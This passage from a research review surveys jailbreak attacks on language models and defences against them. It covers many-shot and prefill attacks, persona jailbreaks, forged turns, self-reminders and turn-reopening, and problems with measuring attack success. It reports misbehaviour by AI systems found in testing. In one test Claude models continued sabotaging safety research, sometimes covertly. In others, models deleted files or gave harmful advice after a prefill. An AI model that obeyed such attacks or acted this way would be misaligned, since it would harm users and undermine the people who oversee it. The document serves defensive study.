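| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 39.5% → 3.5% | 44.0% → 3.8% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 43.5% → 3.8% | 50.0% → 4.2% | 46.0% → 0% | 47.5% → 0% |
| GPT-4o, HarmBench | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.7% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
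| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 10.1% → 4.3% | 10.6% → 4.6% | 100% → 0% | 96.2% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HarmBench | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.8% → 4.5% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AdvBench | 10.2% → 4.0% | 10.6% → 4.3% | 88.9% → 0% | 95.7% → 0% |

With the defence, every many-shot rate is between 3.5% and 4.9%, whether it started at 96% or 10%, and every rate for the conversational attacks is zero. Because these many-shot rates are so similar, the remaining few percent may reflect the judge's errors more than the models' behaviour. The many-shot rates are nominally for 32 examples, but the table seems to give each model's highest rate, since elsewhere in the paper Qwen2.5 7B is at 22% with 32 examples and reaches 39.5% only with 256. That would also explain the paper's conflicting reports of Llama's 63.5%.

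SafeEnd had little effect on harmless use. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, which has a similar purpose, Llama's rate rose from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's from 1.6% to 3.2%. None of the four models lost more than 0.7 points on either of two tests of long-document understanding.

### A strong correction or the last word

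Chen and colleagues explain how one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples by extending their account of examples as implicit fine-tuning. They argue that safety training has taught the model to treat many different harmful requests alike, so a single refusal produces a large, concentrated update, while the harmful examples produce weak, scattered ones. They don't measure either kind of update.

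Their own test of position makes this explanation doubtful. They moved the refusal around in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, with these results:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Escalation, HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refusal | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0% |

The refusal lowered the many-shot rate by only 5.5 points when it was placed at the start of the prompt. If it worked by producing an unusually strong update, it should have helped a lot in any position. An older defence with ten refusal examples lowered the rate by 8.5 points, so adding more refusals didn't help much either. Chen and colleagues could reply that later training steps can undo earlier ones, and that harmful examples followed the refusal in both of the weaker positions.

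That reply leaves a more basic problem. The equation adds the refusal's effect to the activations at the harmful request, but an example placed after the request can't change those activations, and neither can a prefill. Only examples in the start and middle positions could produce the effect in the equation, and those were the positions that worked badly. In the end position, the refusal must affect later tokens, around the point where the model begins its reply.

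Results with longer prompts are also evidence against the idea that the model weighs one refusal against all the harmful examples. As the number of examples grew from 32 to 256, the attack's success rate with the defense stayed at or below about 4% in Llama and Qwen, and below 3% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the simple mixture, a refusal cancels a fixed amount of evidence, so eight times as many harmful examples should have outweighed it, and plain averaging predicts the same result.

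The simpler explanation is that the refusal comes last in the context, just before the model's reply. The model can't be simply repeating the refusal, because it still answers harmless requests. But when a request is harmful, the nearest example of a response to a similar request is now a refusal.

Two further controls would help settle the matter. One would make the refusal the last example before the request, to test whether it only has to be more recent than the harmful examples. The other would put neutral text after the request, to test whether interrupting the pattern is enough.

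### Reminding ChatGPT who it is

The idea of surrounding a request with safe text is older than many-shot jailbreaking. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put two sentences before the user's message and one after it, telling ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful content. They collected 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website and combined each with ten harmful requests. All but one of the prompts told the model to play a character exempt from the usual rules, so the experiment largely tested the defense against personas.

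The reminder reduced the average success rate from 67% to 19% in ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), from 20% to 5% in GPT-4 and from 14% to 5% in Llama 2 13B. ChatGPT's rate fell by 71%, somewhat more than activation capping achieved against persona prompts in other models. In Vicuna 13B, the rate fell only from 87% to 70%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the exception to Vicuna's training, which put little emphasis on values. This is plausible because Vicuna readily followed instructions to play an unrestricted character, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain why it ignored the reminder. If this explanation is right, a few sentences can bring back the safe Assistant only in models whose post-training has already established it.

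A reminder before the message worked better than one after it, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found, and using both worked best. Xie and colleagues suggest that a statement of identity has the most influence at the beginning because training prompts usually put it there. The jailbreaks were also at most several hundred words long, so the opening reminder was never far from the reply, whereas in a many-shot prompt tens of thousands of tokens can separate them. A description of the Assistant may work best early and an example of refusal may work best late, but nobody has varied content, position and prompt length in a single experiment.

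In another test, they tried to get ChatGPT to reveal private email addresses that it might have memorised. With a persona jailbreak alone, it gave an address for 63% of the more common type, and the reminder reduced this to 21%. When the attack also included a forged acknowledgement, in which ChatGPT seemed to have already accepted the role, the success rate was 93% without the reminder and 80% with it.

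Part of the difference comes from the higher starting point. The reminder divided the odds of success by about 6 in the first case, but only by about 3.4 in the second, after the forged acknowledgement. This agrees with the experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 often kept to a position that it seemed to have taken in an earlier reply. A character may be harder to replace once the model appears, in the context, to have agreed to play it.

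Xie and colleagues also tested the reminder on 12 ordinary language tasks, such as translation and summarising. Most scores hardly changed. The largest fall, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, where ChatGPT sometimes gave more cautious, neutral answers. But a model has no reason to refuse a translation, so these tasks don't measure how often the reminder would make it refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

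### Teaching a model to turn back

Safe text earlier in the context can't change the opening words of a prefilled reply, because the attacker has already written them. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of in-context examples as a defence for nine open models. The assistant refused from the start in one kind, while in the other it began by agreeing, then used a word such as "however" and refused. The attack prefilled six tokens.

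Averaged over the nine models, the jailbreak success rate on AdvBench was 62% without examples, 50% with plain refusals and 11% with a varied set of examples that turned back. Increasing the number of examples from 2 to 16 made those that turned back more effective but hardly changed the effect of plain refusals. With the examples that turned back, the success rate was still 63% in Mistral 7B, and on SorryBench, another collection of harmful requests, the average fell only from 57% to 40%.

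The weakness of plain refusals is evidence that a prefill does not work mainly by suggesting an unsafe speaker. If it did, several examples of the same assistant refusing should have made that speaker less likely and reduced compliance in most models. In Vicuna 7B, the compliance rate was 92.5% without these examples and 93.7% with them. The models lacked an example of how to stop a reply that had started badly. This fits the bypass reading, and Qi and colleagues also found that a few hundred such examples in training can teach a model to recover.

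The defence weakened when an attacker combined the prefill with a persona. In Vicuna 7B, examples that turned back reduced the success rate of prefilling alone from 90% to 10%, but with an added prompt assigning an evil persona, they reduced it only from 100% to 75%. In Falcon 7B, the combined attack still succeeded only 10% of the time. The main drawback was that most of the models refused many more harmless requests, and larger models did no better. Xue and colleagues suspect that sentences that begin one way and then turn back are too rare in training data for a model to learn when to use them.

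### Reopening the Assistant's turn

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give the model new chances to refuse while it is writing a reply. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the text, adds to the copy the markers that normally open the Assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original reply continues unchanged.

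To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT model to write long harmful answers. They then prefilled other models' replies with up to 2,500 tokens of these answers. The following refusal rates are for Gemma 2 9B after 500 prefilled tokens.

| Requests | No defence | Recovery training | Reopened turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% | 90.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 56.0% | 85.0% |
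| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% | 79.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 61.3% | 93.6% |

The recovery training follows the method of Qi and colleagues, who used harmful openings of at most 100 tokens. It still helped when the openings were 500 tokens long, but far less than in their own test. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 prefilled tokens, but more than 95% of the time when its turn was reopened, even after 500 tokens.

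This comes close to the missing test of whether a prefill makes a model adopt a character. Hundreds of tokens of harmful text remained in the context, labelled as the Assistant's own words. If they had established a character who refuses nothing, that character should have continued after the marker, but the model usually refused as soon as it could begin a turn. An unexpected marker doesn't trigger refusals by itself, because Gemma 2 9B with this defence refused at most 0.6% of the time on seven ordinary benchmarks and 6.2% of the time on XSTest.

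The experiment still used the same request throughout, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a new one. The result also may not extend to many-shot prompts, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. In those prompts, hundreds of compliant answers already follow a marker for the Assistant's turn, so one more marker might lead to another compliant answer. Similarly, many models complied after the forged replies that Russinovich and Salem used, though those replies contained less objectionable material than 500 tokens of openly harmful instructions.

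A second version of the defence runs a probe on the activations at the inserted marker and stops the reply if the probe classifies it as harmful. On the open models, it stopped nearly all the prefilled replies up to 2,500 tokens. It also worked on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when its turn was reopened. This model's activations at the marker therefore encoded that the reply was harmful, even though the model often didn't refuse. As with Vicuna and the reminder, reopening the turn helps only if the model has learned to refuse at that point.

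### Refusals that the model really wrote

In the experiments so far, the defender supplied the refusals in the context. A model's own refusals also stay in the conversation, and Wolf and colleagues treat them as evidence that the speaker is well-behaved, which should make later refusals more likely. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and found that the effect depends on the model.

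Jordan wrote 60 requests for a negative opinion, each asking the model to name one real institution of a certain type that deserved a particular criticism. An exaggerated version asked the model to rank every such institution, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The models nearly always declined at least part of the exaggerated request. Jordan then made the original request and compared the results with those from making it on its own.

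Five of the nine models complied with the smaller request significantly less often if they had just refused an exaggerated request on an *unrelated* topic. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 complied more often, by 17 and 11 percentage points. These increases could not occur if a refusal always counted as evidence for a more cautious speaker.

Even the decreases may have little to do with refusal. When the first question was harmless and the model answered it, compliance with the next request also fell in all nine models, by 18 points on average. However, Jordan used harmless questions on the same topic and notes that the study has no matching condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic.

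After refusing the exaggerated version of the *same* request, Opus 5 complied with the smaller one 66% of the time, compared with 29% when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also complied more often after refusing. Compliance fell from 25% to 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 59% to 43% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jordan's explanation is that a model tries to stay consistent with what its refusal covered. If it refused to present a ranking as objective truth, it can still offer a single opinion without contradicting itself.

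The opinions were mostly harmless, so a rise in compliance here isn't a successful jailbreak. Jordan also tested requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A previous refusal didn't significantly increase compliance with them in any of the six models, and in Opus 5 compliance fell by 13 points.

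Multilingual safety tests that Jordan cites show a much larger effect. Attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. This comparison is observational. A model is more likely to refuse at first when a request is plainly harmful, and it would probably have refused that request later anyway.

### Position, cost and attackers who adapt

The methods differ in more than their success rates. For Any-Depth Alignment, the table describes the version that reopens the turn.

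| Method | Position of the safe text | Length | Cost to harmless use | Attacker who knows the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain refusals | Before the harmful examples | 20 exchanges | Not tested | Not tested |
| Warnings | Before and after the prompt | A paragraph and a sentence | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeEnd | After the request | One exchange | Refusals up by at most 1.6 points | Not tested |
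| Self-reminders | Before and after the message | Three sentences | Small on most tasks, refusals not tested | Mostly held |
| Examples that turn back | Before the request | 2 to 16 exchanges | Many more refusals | Weaker when the attack adds a persona |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Inside the reply | A role marker at each check | Very low on ordinary tasks | Not tested |

The two methods that act closest to the start of a turn, SafeEnd and Any-Depth Alignment, have the best balance of effectiveness and measured drawbacks. This comparison is inexact because the studies used different attacks, models and judges. Any-Depth Alignment may also let some harmful text through before its first check.

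The last column is the weakest part of the evidence. Only Xie and colleagues designed attacks against their own defence. In two attacks, they told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's message. The reminder still mostly worked, though how well depended on the attack's wording. SafeEnd has an advantage because the company adds its text last, so an attacker can't place anything after it. But its example is fixed and public, so an attacker could prepare the model for it. Chen and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. None of these methods protects open models much, because the person running the software can switch them off.

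### What easy reversal says about the character

A few sentences or a single refusal largely undid the effect of dozens or hundreds of harmful examples. Seeding therefore doesn't disable the Assistant or fix how the model answers from then on. In a reminder placed after the question, Anil and colleagues told Claude 2.0 to reply only if this didn't conflict with "your principles", without saying what those were. A character without scruples would have found no conflict, so the model seems to have taken the phrase to mean the Assistant's principles, even after 205 answers in which the assistant had shown none.

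The reversals also limit how far Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to these attacks. Its conditions don't cover a speaker who goes back to refusing after one example, so it doesn't guarantee that a longer attack would overcome a defender who writes last.

But the character may have changed even if the safe Assistant is easy to restore. A clerk who becomes polite when the manager walks in may still have been rude all morning. On the role-play view, characters should be easy to replace in both directions, and the Assistant has also proved easy to displace.

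The experiments also don't show whether the safe text removed the influence of the seeded text or only overrode it for one reply. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove the reminder after the model refuses and then make another harmful request. If the model complied, the seeded text would have kept its influence. If it refused, its first refusal might have sustained the Assistant, which Jordan's results suggest would happen in some models but not others.

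## Evidence from deployed systems and developers' reports

Most of the public evidence about jailbreaks that people try on ChatGPT or Claude in everyday use comes from prompts that users share online and from companies' reports on their own products. Nobody controls these attempts the way researchers control an experiment, where they choose the prompts and can send the same request again without the seeded text.

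### Jailbreaks shared on public forums

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early survey named after a well-known persona that was supposedly free of ChatGPT's rules. It collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. It identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them.

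The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 79% of those accounts shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days and produced nine jailbreaks each on average. Reddit and Discord were the main places to share jailbreaks until August 2023. From September, about three quarters of the jailbreaks came from prompt-sharing websites.

Personas were probably common in this collection, since nearly all the public jailbreaks in Xie and colleagues' self-reminder experiment used one. But the collection's prompts averaged 555 tokens, 50% longer than ordinary shared prompts, and often combined several techniques, so their success rates can't be used to determine how much a persona contributed. Chowdhury and colleagues later addressed this problem by testing each part separately.

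Shen and colleagues tested six models on questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Five jailbreak prompts succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. These were the best prompts in a large collection, so their results show what a persistent user could find but reveal little about the typical jailbreak. Success rates were highest for political lobbying (86%), legal opinions (79%) and pornography (76%). A chat model might well write a lobbying letter or offer a legal opinion without a jailbreak, so the high rates in those two categories are weak evidence that the prompts overcame a refusal.

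After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Such a small change would leave a persona essentially the same, so the update had probably made ChatGPT, or a filter in front of it, better at recognising familiar prompts without making the model much better at resisting the characters they described.

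The survey doesn't show how many people used these prompts or what they did with the answers. Only the companies that run the models have records of those conversations.

### Prefilling as a product feature

Some kinds of seeding were official features. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers write the first words of Claude's replies to enforce a format, skip an introduction or keep a character consistent in role-play. For role-play, a developer could start a reply with the character's name in brackets. According to the page, this works even in longer conversations, especially when the system prompt also assigns the role. The page gives no measurements, but the advice fits the experiments in which personas faded unless the conversation kept supplying in-character text.

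In the page's main example, a user asks Claude for its favourite colour. The developer has already written most of the reply. In it, Claude says it has no favourite but would pick green, and the text stops at the word "because". Claude then has to give a reason for a choice it didn't make. Wang and colleagues later used the same kind of trivial preference to test whether models notice a prefill.

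Anthropic withdrew prefill with the Claude 4.6 models, the first of which appeared in February 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that the models have become capable enough that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it", and lists a replacement for each former use. One such use was getting around unnecessary refusals. The guide now recommends a clearly worded request instead, because Claude has become better at judging when to refuse.

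The explanation doesn't mention jailbreaks, but the change removed the most direct way to bypass a refusal, because the technique developers used against unnecessary refusals also works against necessary ones.

Developers can still write complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on tests of the model, calls this full-turn prefill. It is the same technique as the forged turns in the earlier experiments. The prefilling in those experiments is what Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill, where the caller leaves the last reply unfinished. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefill as the more powerful of the two, so the change removed the stronger attack and left the weaker one available.

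### Restrictions on editing earlier turns

Claude's reasoning reaches the caller in encrypted blocks, which the caller sends back with the next request so that the model can use them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before each block are the ones that produced it, and the request fails if they aren't. The check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

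Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the text before a block.

The check resembles the signed histories that Russinovich and Salem proposed against forged replies, but it gives less protection to the record of who said what than to Claude's reasoning, which it protects much better. A developer can have the affected reasoning blocks removed, and the edited conversation then goes through. A history invented from scratch would presumably contain no genuine blocks to check.

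Checking whether a conversation's history has been altered also complicates some defences. Anthropic warns that software may need changes if it inserts system reminders into earlier turns or replaces old turns with a summary. A developer who adds safe text to the middle of a conversation is also editing the history, and the check detects only that the text has changed, not whether the change is a reminder or a forgery.

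### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, written when the interface still accepted prefills, reports that prefilling sometimes produced harmful replies. An internal test found that the problem was "quite serious" in an early version of Opus 4. Further work reduced it, but it remained slightly worse than in previous models. The card gives no rates for either version.

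Anthropic gives one example from an automated audit. The assistant had refused a dangerous request and the user had become aggressive. The next reply was prefilled with an opening in which the assistant changed its mind, and the model went on to give the harmful advice. Anthropic's caption says the model did this to stay consistent with the prefilled text. That may be right, but one transcript isn't enough to tell whether the model was trying to be consistent, the prefill had skipped the refusal, or the character had changed. The example does show that an earlier refusal doesn't always protect the model from a prefill.

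According to the card, Opus 4 acted on harmful requests about 25% of the time on one many-shot jailbreaking evaluation from Anil and colleagues' work, about as often as Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The attack was public by April 2024, so a year of further development had made little difference to how the models themselves responded.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4 often complied when a system prompt assigned them an openly criminal role. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training data with harmful system prompts, though it doubts that this was the sole cause. After several changes to the training, the final model complied very rarely. When it did, the conversation generally included both a harmful system prompt and a long prefill, which usually had to be reinserted on every turn.

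The later turns needed their own prefills, which suggests that one prefilled reply wasn't enough to establish a lasting character. This is close to the test that the prefilling experiments left out, and it favours the bypass reading. But Anthropic reports it as a general impression, without saying how many attempts it rests on or how often the model complied when only the first reply was prefilled.

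### Later Claude models

By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was using an automated audit to measure susceptibility to forged turns. An investigator model sets up a scenario, plays the user, makes up tool outputs and can insert harmful turns as if the tested model had written them. A judge model scores how badly the tested model behaves afterwards.

These scores are not attack success rates. The investigator selects what to insert during each run, so two models don't face identical text. Anthropic also points out that an average can't distinguish rare, severe failures from frequent, mild ones. A model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

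The withdrawal of prefilling also changed the audit. The investigator could still prefill part of a reply from Opus 4.6, but Anthropic told it to do this less and to insert complete turns more often. Anthropic also told the judge that bad behaviour after a partial prefill didn't represent an opportunity for real misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores. This makes sense for estimating risk to the public, but it excludes from those scores some of the most relevant evidence of how strongly a model continues an established speaker.

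Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". Fable 5 has the same weights but more safeguards. After forged turns, Mythos 5 scored about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. It was also more likely to continue harmful actions that it had supposedly begun on its own initiative. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other alignment measures.

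Newer models therefore aren't always better at breaking with a bad history. The card for Mythos 5 doesn't explain the regression, but it includes a review of the alignment assessment by Mythos Preview, which had access to many of the company's internal discussions. The review lists susceptibility to prefills among the regressions. It says that staff had expected some regressions as side effects of improvements elsewhere, but doesn't specify whether this was one of them.

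### A test by the UK AI Security Institute

The same card contains the best figures on this question, which come from an outside group, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research agents. In one version, nothing suggested sabotage, and Mythos 5 never attempted it. In the other, the record showed that the agent had already started to compromise the research, and the institute measured how often each model actively continued the sabotage.

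| Model | Continued the sabotage | Of these cases, reasoning and output disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 14% | 69% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |

The second column covers only cases where the inserted record included reasoning, and the institute treats a mismatch as a sign of covert behaviour. The column's figures for the last three models must be based on far fewer cases than its figure for Mythos 5.

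This evidence is useful because it compares the two versions. Mythos 5 didn't start the sabotage itself, so the 14% of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage depend on the record of earlier misconduct. The effect is real, but the model didn't actively continue the sabotage in the other 86% of cases. The result doesn't show whether Mythos 5 inferred a different character or simply continued the task as it found it.

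The institute is cautious about what the figures mean in practice, since a deployed model may never encounter such a history. But one could arise without an attacker. A model might misjudge what a user wants and only later learn the truth, or let small violations grow into larger ones. The institute also suggests that some contexts might change a model's persona. In any of these cases, a tendency to continue the behavior would prolong a single lapse.

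The results are also harder to interpret because all the models could reliably distinguish the institute's safety research scenarios from real use when asked. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 1.3% of the continuation runs, but a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

In a related test, Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that point and had several models continue them. In earlier work of this kind, a model had looked worse when it continued its own sessions. Anthropic attributes this to selection, because the researchers had picked sessions in which that model misbehaved. They therefore averaged over sessions from different models. Mythos 5 still acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, although such behaviour was rare overall.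 Because of this selection effect, part of the apparent influence of the context in any test that starts from a real history may be a tendency the model already had.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models doesn't cover prefilling. The non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran an open-source version of the audit on models from several developers, and the card reports six measures, including cooperation with misuse and sycophancy. The Huawei study provides better evidence on prefilling in OpenAI's and Google's models, although OpenAI's interface may have prevented a fair test.

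People outside the companies can examine the cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is but doesn't test the models.

While Anthropic's interface accepted prefills, anyone with an account could test them, and the study of prefill awareness depended on this access. Outside researchers generally can't repeat such experiments on Claude models from 4.6 onwards, because the interface no longer accepts prefills for them. This restriction protects the public from partial prefills, but it also means that most evidence about how these models respond to such prefills will come from Anthropic or from partners with special access.

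### A model and the service around it

A company can also use a separate filter to stop a harmful reply without changing how the model continues a character. In 2023, such filters had little effect. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the success rate of shared jailbreaks by 9 percentage points, and two other filters by 3 and 2 points.

Anthropic now relies heavily on such safeguards. Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests on dangerous topics, such as biology and cybersecurity, and pass them to Opus 4.8. This happened in more than half of about 440 automated attempts to elicit misuse, and Anthropic found Fable 5 less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 or other recent models. Yet Fable 5 has the weights that did worse on prefills. A service can therefore have a low rate of harm even if its underlying model readily continues a harmful conversation history.

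A deployed system can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of prompt injection in coding tasks, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.3% of the time. But Opus 4.8, an older model, had answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An outside tester who didn't know which model had replied would have attributed the older model's weakness to Fable 5.1.

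Gray Swan, the firm that ran this test, also found a mistake in the figures for previous cards. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first. The error could matter a good deal because, in several experiments, reasoning changed how a model responded to seeded text.

### Open-weight models

These restrictions all depend on software between the caller and the model. A hosted service receives a list of messages, rejects an unfinished reply, checks parts of the history and adds the role markers before passing the tokens to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run these steps on their own computer or leave them out.

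Such a user controls the whole token stream. They can edit the chat template, insert real special tokens anywhere, and start generation in the middle of the Assistant's reply. Developers cannot stop them from prefilling, because the model only continues the tokens it receives.

The remaining protection is what the model learned in training, such as the ability to recover from a bad opening. But the user can also change the weights by fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama 2's refusals with only 100 harmful examples. Seeding is still easier, since it requires no training and works immediately.

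Some open models often give harmful answers even without a jailbreak. Dolly, an early open model for commercial use, did so 86% of the time in Shen and colleagues' tests, which left few refusals for a persona to overcome. Developers also can't update copies of open models that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that hosts its own model can replace it for everybody at once, as OpenAI did in November 2023.

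This exposure depends on who runs the model. If a company builds a customer service app on an open model, its customers can usually write only the user's messages, and the company can strip role markers and keep the history on its own servers. Customers so restricted can't put text at the start of the model's reply, which the Huawei study found far more effective than putting it in the user's message.

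## What an attack success rate says about control by a character

Most experiments on seeding report an attack success rate (ASR), and the rates run from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same kind of attack. Differences between models explain part of this range. Much of the rest depends on factors unrelated to characters, namely what experimenters ask, how often they ask it and what they count as success.

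### What goes into the number

An ASR is usually the share of requests for which an attack succeeds, rather than a share of attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of the probability that an attack gets a model to do something prohibited, for a request drawn from some population of harmful requests. They argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if both accurately estimate the same kind of probability.

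Badly chosen requests can spoil the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which models had shown attack success rates between 31% and 52% without any jailbreak. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about politics. They judged two others clearly acceptable to answer and seven borderline. A model that answers such requests may still be in the Assistant's character, because the Assistant would answer many of them too.

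The judge adds errors of its own. Let α be the true share of harmful replies, t the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected ASR is then

tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose two models each give harmful replies half of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the ASR is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the ASR is 46%. The first model looks less safe by ASR, although both give harmful replies equally often.

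Seeding a character makes this kind of error more likely because it changes how replies sound as well as what they contain. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models with an attack that places each request inside a science-fiction story with several characters. Searching for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 66%, a language model with a detailed scoring guide gave 37%, and a small classifier trained on human preferences gave 0%. Without human labels, nobody can tell which figure was closest to the true rate.

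### Replies that comply and contain nothing

A model can avoid refusing and still give a useless answer. Nguyen and colleagues also tried translating requests into languages with little text on the web. The ASR was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases and 2.7% when measured with the scoring guide. In 31 of the 50 final replies they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

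The scoring guide comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their benchmark has 313 requests that leading models refuse and that have checkable answers. A judge model decides whether a reply refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales that run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with nothing in it.

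Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's averaged 0.01 higher. The phrase search also ranked jailbreaks poorly. On GPT-3.5, its ranking correlated at −0.39 with the human one, so it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher.

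One of the nine was a judge they trace to Shah and colleagues' persona experiment, and it overstated the ratings by 0.23. In Shah and colleagues' own check, their judge erred in the opposite direction, missing about a third of the harmful replies. The two checks probably used different standards. A bigoted speech in a persona's voice is harmful, but it gives an attacker little to use.

Usefulness can be the wrong standard for studying characters. In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, a model replies with villainous laughter, announces that it no longer cares about anything, and then only splits the user's question into pieces. Two older judges scored this as a complete success, while StrongREJECT scored it as zero. Zero is right as a measure of danger. But the laughter is stronger evidence of a new speaker than competent instructions in the Assistant's usual tone would be, because skipping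 a refusal wouldn't by itself produce laughter.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, separated the loss of quality from the refusal. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. If B is a model's normal accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak, the tax is

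(B − J) / B.

A fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, with no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded. The largest losses in accuracy came from a method that uses another model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. Many-shot prompts mostly preserved accuracy, but in one test on biology questions they got Llama 3.1 70B to answer less than 20% of the time. So an attack can fail often and still leave the model's abilities intact when it works.

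Nikolić and colleagues found no smaller tax in larger Llama models, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a smaller tax in more capable Claude models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. The two studies' results may differ partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid the text in a cipher, which the weaker models often couldn't decode. Zhu and colleagues also scored each jailbreak by the best of ten ways of asking the question, to estimate what a determined attacker could get.

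The jailbreaks without ciphers, which included role-play, reduced the accuracy of models from Claude Sonnet 4 upwards by less than 10%. A ghost or a pirate should be worse at molecular biology than the Assistant, so the small loss suggests that these models kept the Assistant's knowledge even when they answered in another character's voice. This is weak evidence, because a jailbreak can also cast the model as an expert.

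### One attempt or fifty

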